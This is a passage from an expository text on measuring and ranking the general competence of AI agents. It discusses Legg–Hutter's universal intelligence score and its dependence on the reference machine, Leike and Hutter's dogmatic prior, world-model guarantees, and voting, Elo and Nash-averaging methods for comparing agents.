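Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8, we say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Legg and Hutter want their score to reward agents for expecting the simple pattern, even though this sometimes leads to failure.

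In one example, a man points to twenty $10 notes in turn, and each time you say "yes" you get the note. After twelve rounds, saying "yes" again is clearly the sensible choice, but if you say it in the thirteenth round, he will shoot you. Someone who hadn't noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. The version of the game in which "yes" always wins the note has a shorter description and therefore more weight, so the sensible player does better on average.

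This is a good reason for the weights if we want to measure reasoning. It is less convincing for general competence, since we may care more about the environments an agent is likely to meet, or those where success is important. For example, the formula would give almost no weight to a surgeon's operating theatre, because it is very complex.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, raises the related objection that Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, whereas the programs in this score are questions put to the agent. Longer programs pose harder questions and arguably deserve more weight. However, if infinitely many environments share a finite total weight, their weights must eventually shrink towards zero.

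Hibbard also points out that, on any reference machine, a finite number of environments determines all but an arbitrarily small part of the score. A game whose shortest program is 100 bits longer than another's gets about 10³⁰ times less weight. The effect is even greater if early rewards count for more than later ones, because a few lucky moves at the start of a simple game can then outweigh great skill in a difficult one.

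### Three agents in three environments

A small example shows how much the weights matter. The table gives three agents' success rates in three environments and their scores under two sets of weights.

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score with equal weights | Score with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
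| C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With equal weights, C comes first, followed by A and B. With half the weight on the first environment, A's score is

(1/2 × 0.9) + (1/4 × 0.1) + (1/4 × 0.5) = 0.60

and A overtakes C. Legg and Hutter's formula would give these weights if the shortest programs for the three environments were 1, 2 and 2 bits long.

On another reference machine, the second environment might have the one-bit program and the others two-bit programs. C would then score 0.575, B 0.475 and A 0.40, so A would drop from first place to last. If the second environment gets 80% of the weight and the others get 10% each, B comes first with 0.55, followed by C with 0.53 and A with 0.22.

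We might reduce this dependence by accounting for the default, which is the success rate without any agent. Suppose the defaults are 0.8, 0.05 and 0.1. The next table shows each agent's gain over the default, and that gain divided by the largest possible gain, which is 0.2, 0.95 and 0.9. The averages use equal weights.

| Agent | Gains | Average gain | Gains divided by the room above the default | Average |
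|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.18 | 0.50, 0.05, 0.44 | 0.33 |
| B | −0.30, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.12 | −1.50, 0.58, 0.11 | −0.27 |
| C | −0.40, 0.45, 0.80 | 0.28 | −2.00, 0.47, 0.89 | −0.21 |

For any fixed set of weights, subtracting the default leaves the order of the agents unchanged, because it lowers every agent's average by the same amount, here 0.32. The gains still show that B and C do harm in the first environment.

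Dividing each gain by the room above the default puts A first, because it multiplies gains in the first environment by 5 and gains in the others by only slightly more than 1. The agents rank in the same order as if we had weighted their original success rates by about 70%, 15% and 15%. Most of the weight goes to the environment where an agent is least needed, even though the division may look like a fair way to adjust for easy environments. Choosing a unit for the gain in each environment is therefore another way of choosing weights.

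### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter argue that the choice of reference machine makes little difference. If a translation program lets one machine imitate another, switching machines adds at most the program's length to any environment's complexity. They expect this length to be small for reasonable machines. But complexity is an exponent in their formula, so even a 10-bit difference can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

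Hibbard shows how to give half the weight to any environment. We build a machine on which the one-digit program "1" computes that environment and every ordinary program begins with eleven zeros. All the other environments together then have a weight of less than 1/1,000. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue gets close to the highest possible score. Legg and Hutter's low ranking of Deep Blue therefore assumes a machine that doesn't give chess such a short program.

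Hutter later proved more damaging results with Jan Leike. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly larger class of environments and discount later rewards. Their main tool is a set of weights they call the dogmatic prior, which we can construct as follows:

1. Choose any policy that a computer can follow, such as doing nothing.
2. Define a new environment that behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of environments for as long as the agent follows this policy. The first time the agent does anything else, its reward becomes 0 for ever, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.
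3. Give this new environment nearly all the weight, and divide the rest among all the environments in the usual proportions.

Suppose the new environment has 100 times as much weight as the usual mixture. An agent with these weights expects disobedience to earn at most 1/101, even if it would earn the maximum reward in every ordinary environment. It therefore keeps following the policy as long as it expects this to earn more than 0.01. It never discovers that the threat is false, because the new environment and the usual mixture give an obedient agent the same observations.

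In a result titled "Some AIXIs are Stupid", Leike and Hutter show that if we choose a terrible policy and give AIXI the dogmatic prior with the corresponding weights, AIXI will follow that policy and get close to the lowest possible score on an ordinary reference machine.

We can get a similar result by keeping AIXI the same and changing only the weights used for scoring. Almost all the weight goes to an environment that sends an agent to hell if its first action is the one AIXI would take, and otherwise gives it the maximum reward forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while agents that start differently score almost 1. When an environment like this has 99.9% of the weight, no agent can score between 0.001 and 0.999, so a single action may cause a huge difference in scores.

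If we instead score agents with the dogmatic prior, the policy we chose gets as close as we like to the highest score any agent could get. This works for every policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is entirely subjective and that AIXI is optimal only relative to a reference machine.

### What defenders can still claim

Defenders of the score can answer that nobody would choose such a machine. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. Their results show that bad weights exist, but not that the weights from an ordinary machine are bad. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They describe Markus Müller's attempt to derive a stable set of probabilities for machines from how briefly they can imitate one another. He found that no such set exists.

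We could instead require short translation programs in both directions between a new machine and a standard one. But a dogmatic machine that gives the threat 100 times the weight of the usual mixture needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. In the other direction, most of the extra length comes from describing the standard machine, the policy and the strength of the threat. This description is short if the policy is to do nothing, so the length limit would have to be strict to exclude every such machine. We would still have to choose the standard machine.

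Another defence is that every measurement needs a convention. Once everyone agrees on a reference machine, an agent's score no longer depends on who calculates it or on which other agents exist, so it is absolute in the sense that matters. But the choice of machine matters more than the choice between metres and feet, because changing the machine can reverse the order of two agents, while changing the unit never affects which of two people is taller.

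A better response might be to look for agents that do well regardless of the reference machine. Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration, since an agent that never tests a threat can't learn that the threat is empty. Tor Lattimore designed an agent, BayesExp, that explores more. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable value approaches zero over time, whichever reference machine it uses.

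However, Leike and Hutter doubt that this is a good standard. An agent could meet it by falling into a trap, since nothing better is achievable from there. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that it predicts will be extremely dangerous or lose a great deal of reward.

### No free lunch

Hibbard considers avoiding the problem by using a finite set of environments. He notes an estimate that the universe contains at most 10⁹⁰ bits of information, so a finite set need not be trivial. A finite set also allows complex environments to have as much weight as simple ones, or more.

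Giving equal weight to every environment of a given size can make the score useless. Hibbard proves this for environments that never return to an earlier state. If all such environments with a given number of states are weighted equally, every agent gets the same score, which is the average of the possible rewards. This is a version of the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all optimisation methods do equally well on average over all possible problems.

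Suppose an agent opens one of two doors in each of two rounds, and in each round each door hides either $1 or nothing. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible environments. Two agents, one sensible and one perverse, both open the left door first. The sensible agent opens it again if it hid $1 and otherwise switches to the right door. The perverse agent does the opposite. Averaged over all 16 environments, each agent earns $1, because what the doors hide in the first round is unrelated to what they hide in the second.

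Now suppose the contents of the doors stay the same in both rounds, which leaves only four of the environments.

| Left door | Right door | Sensible agent | Perverse agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1 | $2 | $2 |
| $1 | Nothing | $2 | $1 |
| Nothing | $1 | $1 | $0 |
| Nothing | Nothing | $0 | $0 |
| Average | | $1.25 | $0.75 |

The sensible agent is now ahead because the first round provides evidence about the second.

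Hibbard's proof applies the same idea to larger environments. For every environment in which an action earns a certain reward in a certain state, the set contains another that is identical except for that reward. The agent can't distinguish the two before it takes the action, and it can't use the information afterwards because the environment never returns to that state. Hibbard thinks the physical universe also never returns to an earlier state, because of the second law of thermodynamics. People can still learn from experience because new situations resemble old ones.

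No agent can therefore be generally competent across all possible environments if they are weighted equally. The weights have to favour worlds in which the past is some guide to the future. Legg and Hutter do this by giving more weight to simpler environments. Hibbard would do it by writing environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical observations and actions and limits on program length. Short programs that do arithmetic tend to respond similarly to similar actions, as the physical world does. His measure also requires a choice of language, but anyone can read the programs and judge whether the environments are reasonable.

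### Other ways to combine results

The table compares the Legg–Hutter score with three alternatives.

| Approach | What varies | How it combines results | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg–Hutter score | Environments and goals | A weighted sum | The reference machine |
| Adaptive test | Environments and goals | An average over a sample | How to generate the environments |
| Capability and generality | Environments, goals or both, depending on the tasks | Two separate numbers | The tasks and a scale of difficulty |
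| Guarantee over goals | Goals only | The worst result, compared with the best possible | The environment and the maximum complexity of a goal |

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) try to turn Legg and Hutter's idea into a practical test for people, animals and machines. A short test can use only a few environments, so they require each one to separate good agents from bad ones and to react immediately to what the agent does. They also require environments to be balanced in their expected scores, so that combining the results makes sense. This would presumably exclude environments like the first one in the three-agent example, where success is 80% likely without any agent. They replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that a computer can calculate.

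The test also adapts to the agent's level, so a tester need not spend most of the time on environments that are much too easy or much too hard. The tester can stop at any point and have an approximate score, which becomes more accurate with more time. Complex environments count for more than they do in Legg and Hutter's formula. But Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say the test measures general intelligence only if unbiased universal machines generate the environments. The problem of the reference machine remains because they still need to say which machines are unbiased.

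Both scores combine how much an agent can do with how evenly it does it. To separate these, we can put tasks on a scale of difficulty and plot the agent's success rate at each level. Capability is the area under this curve. Generality is higher when the successes are concentrated among the easier tasks, so that the agent solves nearly everything up to some level of difficulty and very little above it. If H is the average difficulty of the tasks the agent solves, weighting each level by the success rate there, then

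spread = √(capability × (2H − capability))

and generality is 1 divided by the spread. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond it has a capability of 5, and H is 2.5. The spread is then zero and the generality is infinite. The table compares this agent with three others on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Agent | Success rate | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
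| Beginner at everything | 100% up to difficulty 1, then 0% | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| Chess program | 10% at every difficulty | 1 | 3 | 0.33 |
| All-rounder | 100% up to difficulty 5, then 0% | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
| Erratic expert | 50% at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |

The beginner and the chess program have the same capability, but only the beginner is fully general. Measuring both capability and generality therefore lets us distinguish agents with the same average score, without first dividing the tasks into subjects.

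Generality is harder to compare between agents with different capabilities. The chess program scores as more general than the erratic expert, although it can do only one thing. This is because the spread is largest when the success rate is 50% and shrinks as the rate falls below that. We should therefore compare agents of similar capability or adjust for the difference.

The score also depends on the choice of tasks. The chess program solves 10% of tasks only because one task in ten is a chess problem. If the easy tasks were all chess problems, it would look much more general. We also have to choose a scale of difficulty, which could be based on the resources a task requires, such as the number of steps or the amount of memory. If we instead base it on how many other agents fail, the score is no longer fully absolute.

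### A guarantee for every goal

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary only the goals. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states immediately, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals combine simple ones in a sequence or as alternatives. In one example, a maintenance robot has to either fix a machine by completing a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

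An agent meets their standard if, for every goal up to depth n,

probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × highest probability any agent could achieve

where δ is the agent's maximum failure rate. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, the agent must succeed at least 45% of the time. The standard is absolute because it depends on what is possible in the environment and not on which other agents exist. It also allows for some goals being harder than others.

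We can apply this standard to the three-agent example by treating the three columns as goals in one environment. Suppose the highest achievable success rates are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9. On its worst goal, A achieves 17% of the highest achievable rate, B 22% and C 44%, so C ranks first. This comparison requires no weights, but it ranks each agent only by its worst result.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent meets this standard for goals of depth greater than 1, its policy contains an approximate model of the environment. We can extract this model by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often a stiff door opens when the agent pushes it. We give the agent a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a red button and then get at most 60 openings in its next 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then get more than 60. A competent agent will press the button for the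 more likely result. We then repeat the choice with other numbers in place of 60. If the agent switches from blue to red at about 70, the door probably opens about 70% of the time.

If p is the true probability of a transition, such as the door opening, the error in this estimate is at most

√(2p(1 − p) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is about 0.24 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and about 0.07 at depth 101. By contrast, Richens and colleagues show that an agent that only has to achieve goals at the next step can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about these probabilities.

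The guarantee is very demanding in practice. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, however much they were trained, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and the guarantee was empty. But the agents did well on average, and the models extracted from them became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. An average may therefore be more informative than a guarantee for real agents, but calculating one again requires deciding how much each goal counts.

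*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and agents that can't observe the whole state. In these cases δ has to be below 1/2, because an agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would achieve at least half of the best possible success rate, and we could learn nothing from its choices. The paper also shows that for agents that don't act at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals the agent has to handle.

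His proof for agents with limited observation also shows a weakness of the standard, which ignores how long success takes. After the first action, the agent can achieve the best possible success rate by moving at random. This works because the theorem covers only environments in which every state can be reached from every other, and "eventually" has no deadline. By this standard, a lost tourist who wanders a city until he finds the station does as well as one who uses a map. Cifuentes notes that the theorem might fail if slow success counted for less, but a measure of competence would probably need such a penalty.

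The guarantee also covers only one environment. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. Suppose a warning light in a factory always goes out when a pump stops. A robot can use this regularity to achieve any goal in that factory without knowing whether the pump controls the light or the light's circuit controls the pump. In another factory, where the bulb is missing, the robot would need to know which controls which to tell whether the pump was running.

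## Ranking agents without a common score

In a weighted average, the weights can determine which agent ranks first. If nobody can justify one set of weights, we can compare agents two at a time in each environment, then look for a way to combine the results into a ranking.

### Dominance

One agent dominates another if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Its average is then at least as high however the environments are weighted, so anyone who accepts the list of environments should accept the ranking. Dominance doesn't require a common scale. If one person grows more tomatoes than another and also wins more games of chess, we can rank the first person higher on these two tasks without deciding how many tomatoes a game is worth.

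But one agent rarely dominates another. Suppose one agent has a 90% chance of doing better than another in each new environment. Its chance of doing better in all of them is 35% with ten environments and 0.3% with 54. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) analysed how 25 language models did on eight tasks, such as using a database and shopping online. GPT-4 came first in seven of them but didn't dominate every other model, because at least one did better at online shopping.

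General competence requires many environments, and each additional one gives the weaker agent another chance to win somewhere. Leike and Hutter show what happens when the list includes every environment a computer could simulate. They call a policy Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it. Hutter had proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, which sounds like a distinction. Their later theorem states that every policy is Pareto optimal in this class, including the policy of doing nothing. The proof goes as follows:

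1. Suppose a rival dominates some policy. The two must then act differently after some history that both can reach.
2. Build an environment that reproduces this history. If the agent's next action is the one the policy would take, it gets the maximum reward for ever, and otherwise it gets nothing.
3. The policy does better than its rival in this environment, so the rival doesn't dominate it after all.

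Leike and Hutter call these "buddy environments". In the Two Coins Game, the player who always guesses one has a buddy environment in which both coins land heads in the first round. The player who keeps a tally then guesses two, the other player guesses one again, and the environment gives reward forever only if the second guess was one. A computer can simulate a buddy environment even if it can't run the policy, because the program only has to store one history and one action.

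The buddy environments need only a finite number of internal states, so the theorem also holds for much smaller classes of environments. Excluding complicated environments therefore doesn't help. We would have to exclude the ones that reward arbitrary choices, which requires judging which environments matter, and the purpose of using dominance was to avoid that judgement.

### One environment, one vote

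A less demanding rule counts each environment as a vote for the agent that does better there. The table ranks the three agents from the previous section by their success rates.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A (0.9) | B (0.6) | C (0.9) |
| Second | B (0.5) | C (0.5) | A (0.5) |
| Third | C (0.4) | A (0.1) | B (0.2) |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Whichever agent we call the best, one of the others does better in most environments, although C has the highest average with equal weights. If we compared the agents two at a time and kept the winner, the result would depend on the order of the comparisons. C wins if we start with A and B, because A beats B and then loses to C, but A wins if we start with B and C.

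The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785, and an agent that beats every other agent head to head is now called a Condorcet winner. If three agents were ranked at random in each of three environments, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6%, would produce a cycle.

Voting also leaves out the size of a win. B wins the vote against C even though it beats C by only 0.1 in two environments and loses by 0.7 in the third. Alexander defends this for environments that give rewards. He points out that any such environment has a copy that multiplies every reward by 10,000 and another that multiplies every reward by 0.00001, so the size of a win depends on which version we happened to include. This is a good argument when the rewards have no natural unit, but success rates do have one, so ignoring the size of a win here seems to discard useful information.

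Voting also requires a choice of weights, since giving each environment one vote weights them all equally. If the first environment had two votes, A would beat B and B would beat C, each by three to one, and A would tie with C. The cycle would disappear, and A would have no defeats.

### Arrow's theorem

We might hope that a cleverer voting method would avoid such problems. In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there are limits to this. If a finite number of voters (at least two) rank three or more candidates, no method can meet all of these conditions:

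1. Consistency: it turns every possible combination of votes into a single ranking, without cycles.
2. Unanimity: if every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the final ranking.
3. Independence: the order of two candidates in the final ranking depends only on how the voters order those two.
4. No dictator: there is no voter whose preferences always become the final ranking.

Majority voting between pairs of agents fails the first condition, as the cycle shows. Ranking agents by the first environment alone would make that environment a dictator.

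A third option, the Borda count, gives agents points for their place in each environment, for example one point for each agent they beat. Suppose three environments rank A above B, and two rank B above A, so A leads by three points to two. Now add a weak agent, D, so that the ranking is A, B, D in the first three environments and B, D, A in the other two. A then has 6 points, B has 7 and D has 2. B has overtaken A, although the order of A and B is unchanged in every environment and D never beats B.

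This violates independence, which *Beyond Arrow* (2026) calls the theorem's most demanding condition. For AI models, independence means the order of two models must not depend on how any test ranks a third. A weighted average of scores meets this condition, but it uses more information than the rankings Arrow allows. Averaging also requires us to assume that scores from different environments are on a common scale.

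### Infinitely many voters

Arrow's theorem assumes finitely many voters, but Legg and Hutter's definition covers infinitely many environments. In 1972, the economists Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann worked out which methods meet the unanimity and independence conditions when there are infinitely many voters. Alexander uses their result to compare agents.

The idea is to specify which sets of environments are large enough to win an election. Alexander and Pedersen (2021), in *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning*, call these sets "majorities", although they need not contain more than half of the environments. The majorities together form an ultrafilter if they meet four conditions:

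1. The empty set is not a majority.
2. Adding environments to a majority gives another majority.
3. For any set of environments, either that set or the set of all the others is a majority.
4. The environments that two majorities have in common also form a majority.

The first three conditions are what we would expect of an election. Alexander and Pedersen admit that the fourth is counterintuitive, and ordinary majorities don't meet it. In the three-agent example, A beats B in environments 1 and 3, and B beats C in environments 1 and 2. These majorities share only environment 1, which is not a majority, so C can still beat A.

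The fourth condition rules out such cycles. Alexander counts one agent as more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a majority. Suppose A is ahead of B in one majority and B is ahead of C in another. Then A is ahead of C in every environment that belongs to both majorities. These shared environments form a majority by the fourth condition, so the full set of environments in which A is ahead of C is also a majority by the second. The ordering is therefore transitive. It also compares every pair of agents, and adding a new agent never changes the order of the others.

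With finitely many environments, an ultrafilter always has a dictator, a single environment that decides every comparison. If we split a majority into two parts, one of them must also be a majority. If the first part isn't, all the environments outside it form a majority, and what that majority shares with the original one is the second part. Halving repeatedly, and keeping the part that is a majority each time, takes us from 1,000 environments to a single one in at most ten steps. With infinitely many environments, the halving need not end. An ultrafilter is called free if no single environment is a majority in it, and a free ultrafilter has no dictator.

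Alexander notes a possible loophole in this approach. Arrow's theorem assumes that voters can rank the candidates in any order, but an environment's vote on one pair of agents constrains its votes on others. Some other method might exploit this, although he thinks it would be difficult.

### Teams of agents

Alexander's ordering is simple enough to allow proofs about teams of agents. In one kind of two-agent team, the first agent plays the whole game if the first observation is an even number, and the second agent plays it if the observation is odd. Alexander proves that if each member of one team is more intelligent than the corresponding member of another, the first team is more intelligent than the second.

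This can fail when we compare agents by their averages. In the following table, half of the environments start with an even number and half with an odd one.

| | Even start | Odd start | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| Q | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| R | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| S | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| P and Q as a team | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| R and S as a team | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

P has a higher average than R, and Q has a higher average than S, but R and S make the better team because the rule uses P and Q only where they are weak. Under an ultrafilter, either the even environments or the odd ones form a majority. If the even ones do, R ranks above P and the theorem doesn't apply.

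A second theorem covers a wider class of teams, which wait until the two members would act differently and then choose one to follow, based on what has happened so far. Alexander proves that such a team is always exactly as intelligent as one of its members. Suppose one agent succeeds in every even environment and fails in every odd one, while its partner does the reverse. Together they succeed everywhere, but the ordering ranks the team no higher than its higher-ranked member. Alexander suggests that his comparisons treat intelligence as more uniform than it is. This is a serious fault in a measure of general competence, because succeeding in twice as many environments doesn't raise the team's rank.

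### What the ultrafilter costs

The halving argument shows that no finite set of environments is a majority in a free ultrafilter, so results in any finite number of environments have no effect on the ranking. An agent could fail every test anyone will ever set and still rank above one that passed them all. Alexander concedes that only finitely many environments can exist in reality, but he compares the infinite list to the unlimited memory of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. However, a Turing machine can describe a real computer because any calculation it finishes uses only a finite part of its memory, whereas no finite part of the list affects the ranking under a free ultrafilter.

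Mathematicians have also proved that free ultrafilters exist but that nobody can give an explicit example of one. We can still compare some agents without an example. If A does better than B in all but finitely many environments, every free ultrafilter ranks A higher. But if each does better in infinitely many, some free ultrafilters rank A higher and others rank B higher.

Leike and Hutter's construction shows that the second case is almost universal when agents are compared across all computable environments. Whenever two policies act differently after a history that both can reach, each has a buddy environment in which it beats the other. We can make infinitely many variants of each buddy environment by changing the size of the reward, so the choice of ultrafilter decides which policy ranks higher.

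Alexander presents this freedom as an advantage because the ultrafilter combines many arbitrary choices into one, including the choice of attitude to risk. Suppose one agent stops playing once it has earned one point, and an otherwise identical agent plays on. If environments can also take points away, which agent is better depends on how much we mind losses. Alexander's argument is fair, but people can at least write down a reference machine and argue about it, which they can't do with a free ultrafilter.

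### Ratings from contests

Alexander calls the ratings used in chess "infinitely more practical" than his own method. Arpad Elo designed them to predict the result of a game from one number per player. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of

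1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.76

After each game, a player's rating changes by a fixed number, often 16 or 32, times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With 32, a player rated 1,600 gains about 8 points by beating a player rated 1,400 and drops about 24 by losing. Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 100 to everyone's rating would not change any prediction.

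The formula also predicts the results of games between players who have never met. A gap of 200 points means odds of about 3.16 to 1. If A is 200 points above B and B is 200 above C, the odds multiply, so A should beat C with odds of 10 to 1, or about 91% of the time.

Real results may not fit this pattern even without a cycle. Lanctot and colleagues imagine that A beats B 55% of the time and B beats C 52% of the time, but A beats C 90% of the time. Multiplying the odds from the first two matchups gives A a 57% chance against C, so no set of ratings can match all three results.

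### Cycles

A single rating per agent can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because A's rating would have to be both higher and lower than C's. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, give the example of rock, paper, scissors. All three get the same rating, so Elo's formula predicts that paper will beat rock half the time, when it always does.

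Balduzzi and colleagues also found a cycle among three programs that play Go. One was Zen, and the other two were versions of AlphaGo, one using a network that judges positions (the value version) and one using a network that suggests moves (the policy version). They fitted two rating systems to the results of eight programs. The table shows how often the first program in each pair won and how often each rating system predicted it would win.

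| Pair | Actual | Elo | Extended Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairs. The extended system, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, gets all three right by giving each program two extra numbers, x and y. To predict a game between programs 1 and 2, it adds

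x₁y₂ − y₁x₂

to the difference between their ratings. This term changes sign when the programs swap places, as it should, and it allows cycles. If we treat x and y as coordinates and place rock, scissors and paper at equal distances around a circle, each of them beats the next.

The extension relies on a theorem that splits any table of results, written as log odds, into a part that ratings can explain and a part made up of cycles. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) draws on the same branch of mathematics. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applies a similar idea to people's preferences between a language model's responses. These models predict contests better because they no longer reduce each agent to a place in a ranking. There is still no best program among the three Go programs, since each loses to one of the others.

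### The field of opponents

An agent's rating also depends on which other agents are playing. Balduzzi and colleagues describe three agents in a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. All three win half their games. If we add a copy of C, B has two opponents it nearly always beats, and A has two it nearly always loses to. B then wins 66% of its games, A wins 34% and each copy of C wins 50%. When all agents play each other equally often, Elo ranks them by total wins, so B comes first, although it plays no better than before.

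Copies can also distort ratings when there is no cycle. In Lanctot and colleagues' example, A beats C 90% of the time, but the best-fitting ratings predict 78% when there is one copy of each agent and about 63% when there are ten copies of B. Near-copies are common because developers often train many versions of the same program.

*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) reports a similar problem in a tournament between teams of AI players. According to the Elo ratings, the first-ranked team should have won 62% of its games against the fifth-ranked team, but the fifth-ranked team won or drew 59.7% of them. That figure includes draws, and with enough of them the top team could still have won more games than it lost, so the evidence is weaker than it may seem.

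Balduzzi and colleagues address this with Nash averaging. They imagine a game in which two players each choose a mixture of agents to compete against the other's. There is always a mixture that no other mixture can beat on average, and if there are several, Balduzzi and colleagues use the most even one. Each agent's rating is its average result against this mixture. In the cycle, the mixture gives each agent a weight of one third. Adding a copy of C splits C's share between the two copies, so the ratings don't change.

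The same method can rank agents on tasks, with one player choosing agents and the other choosing the tasks that are hardest for them. In the three-agent example, the second player gives the three environments weights of about 44%, 43% and 13%. All three agents then tie at 0.51. C loses its lead because the environment it is best at gets only about 13% of the weight.

Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to results for 20 agents on 54 Atari video games and found that human players tied with the best programs of the time, although programs had scored higher in most earlier comparisons. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the programs.

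Lanctot and colleagues object that Nash averaging uses very little of the data. With eight programs and eight Atari games, it gave weight to only four games, and four programs tied for first. When they added human scores and a player that moved at random, it again gave weight to four games, but only one was from the original four. For the language models, it gave 86.5% of the weight to online shopping, so GPT-4 tied for first with the older GPT-3.5-turbo. Nash averaging also needs scores on a common scale, because otherwise the second player would choose whichever game has the largest negative scores.

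Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons to disagree with the weights. The method also works only for two-sided contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends the protection against copies to other kinds of games.

### Tasks as voters

Lanctot and colleagues return to voting. They rank the agents on each task by that task's own measure, such as time or points, and combine the rankings with a voting method. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) lists this approach alongside Elo ratings and game-theoretic methods such as Nash averaging.

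Voting can identify a winner that Elo ratings do not. Suppose C beats A in three events out of five and B in three out of five, while A beats B in four out of five. C is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the others in a majority of events. A and C have six wins each, so they get the same Elo rating.

Since Arrow's theorem rules out a perfect method, Lanctot and colleagues ask which properties each method has. A method is Condorcet consistent if it picks a Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It is clone consistent if adding near-copies of an agent doesn't change the result. It is population consistent if, whenever it picks the same winner for two separate groups of tasks, it also picks that winner for the combined group.

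| Method | Condorcet consistent | Clone consistent | Population consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | No | No | Yes |
| Kemeny-Young (the ranking with the fewest disagreements) | Yes | No | No |
| Ranked pairs | Yes | Yes | No |
| Maximal lotteries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No method that always names a definite winner can be both Condorcet consistent and population consistent. Maximal lotteries avoid this by giving each agent a probability of winning, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would get more votes on average. A Condorcet winner gets 100%, and the agents in our three-way cycle get a third each. To produce a full ranking, Lanctot and colleagues remove the winners and repeat the calculation, so agents in a cycle share a level. A tie seems a fair description of the three agents, but it won't satisfy someone who has to choose one.

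The choice of method may matter less in practice than in theory. Nine voting methods all put the same program first on the Atari games and agreed on the relative order of seven of the eight programs. The eighth, A3C, ranked between second and fifth depending on the method. It came first in many games, which helped it most under plurality voting, where only first places count.

Lanctot and colleagues also tested whether voting methods predict game results. They ranked human players using about 28,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game, then compared the rankings with the results of 3,000 other games. Copeland's method, which ranks players by how many others they beat head to head, made fewer errors than Elo ratings, but the Borda count made more.

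*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) looks directly for the ranking with the fewest mistakes about who beats whom. Checking every order is hard, since even 16 agents can be ranked in about 21 trillion ways, so the method gives each agent a rating and adjusts the ratings gradually. A Condorcet winner always gets the highest rating, which isn't true of Elo's system. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses this method to rank game-playing algorithms, treating up to 360 games as voters.

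Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging so that adding copies of a task makes no difference, which stops anyone from tilting the result by including many similar tests. Lanctot and colleagues instead rank agents by voting, where each copy of a task gets a vote, and they want to keep this because it lets users give more weight to the tasks they care about. A ranking should ignore near-copies of an agent, because they add no information about the other agents. But a task may be common in a test because it is common in life, and then it should probably count for more.

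### Ranking language models by preference

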